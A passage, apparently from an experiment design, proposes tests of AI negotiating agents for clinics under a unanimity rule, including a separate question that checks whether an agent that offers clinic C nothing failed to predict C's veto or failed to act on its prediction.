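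The tests should run both with and without an instruction to maximise A's savings, first against scripted voters that follow the assumed rule and then against the agents the clinics would use. If A's agent still offers C nothing under unanimity, the experimenter can ask it in a separate conversation how C would vote. A wrong answer would suggest that the agent failed to predict C's vote. If the answer is right, the agent could predict the veto but did not use the prediction in its offer.
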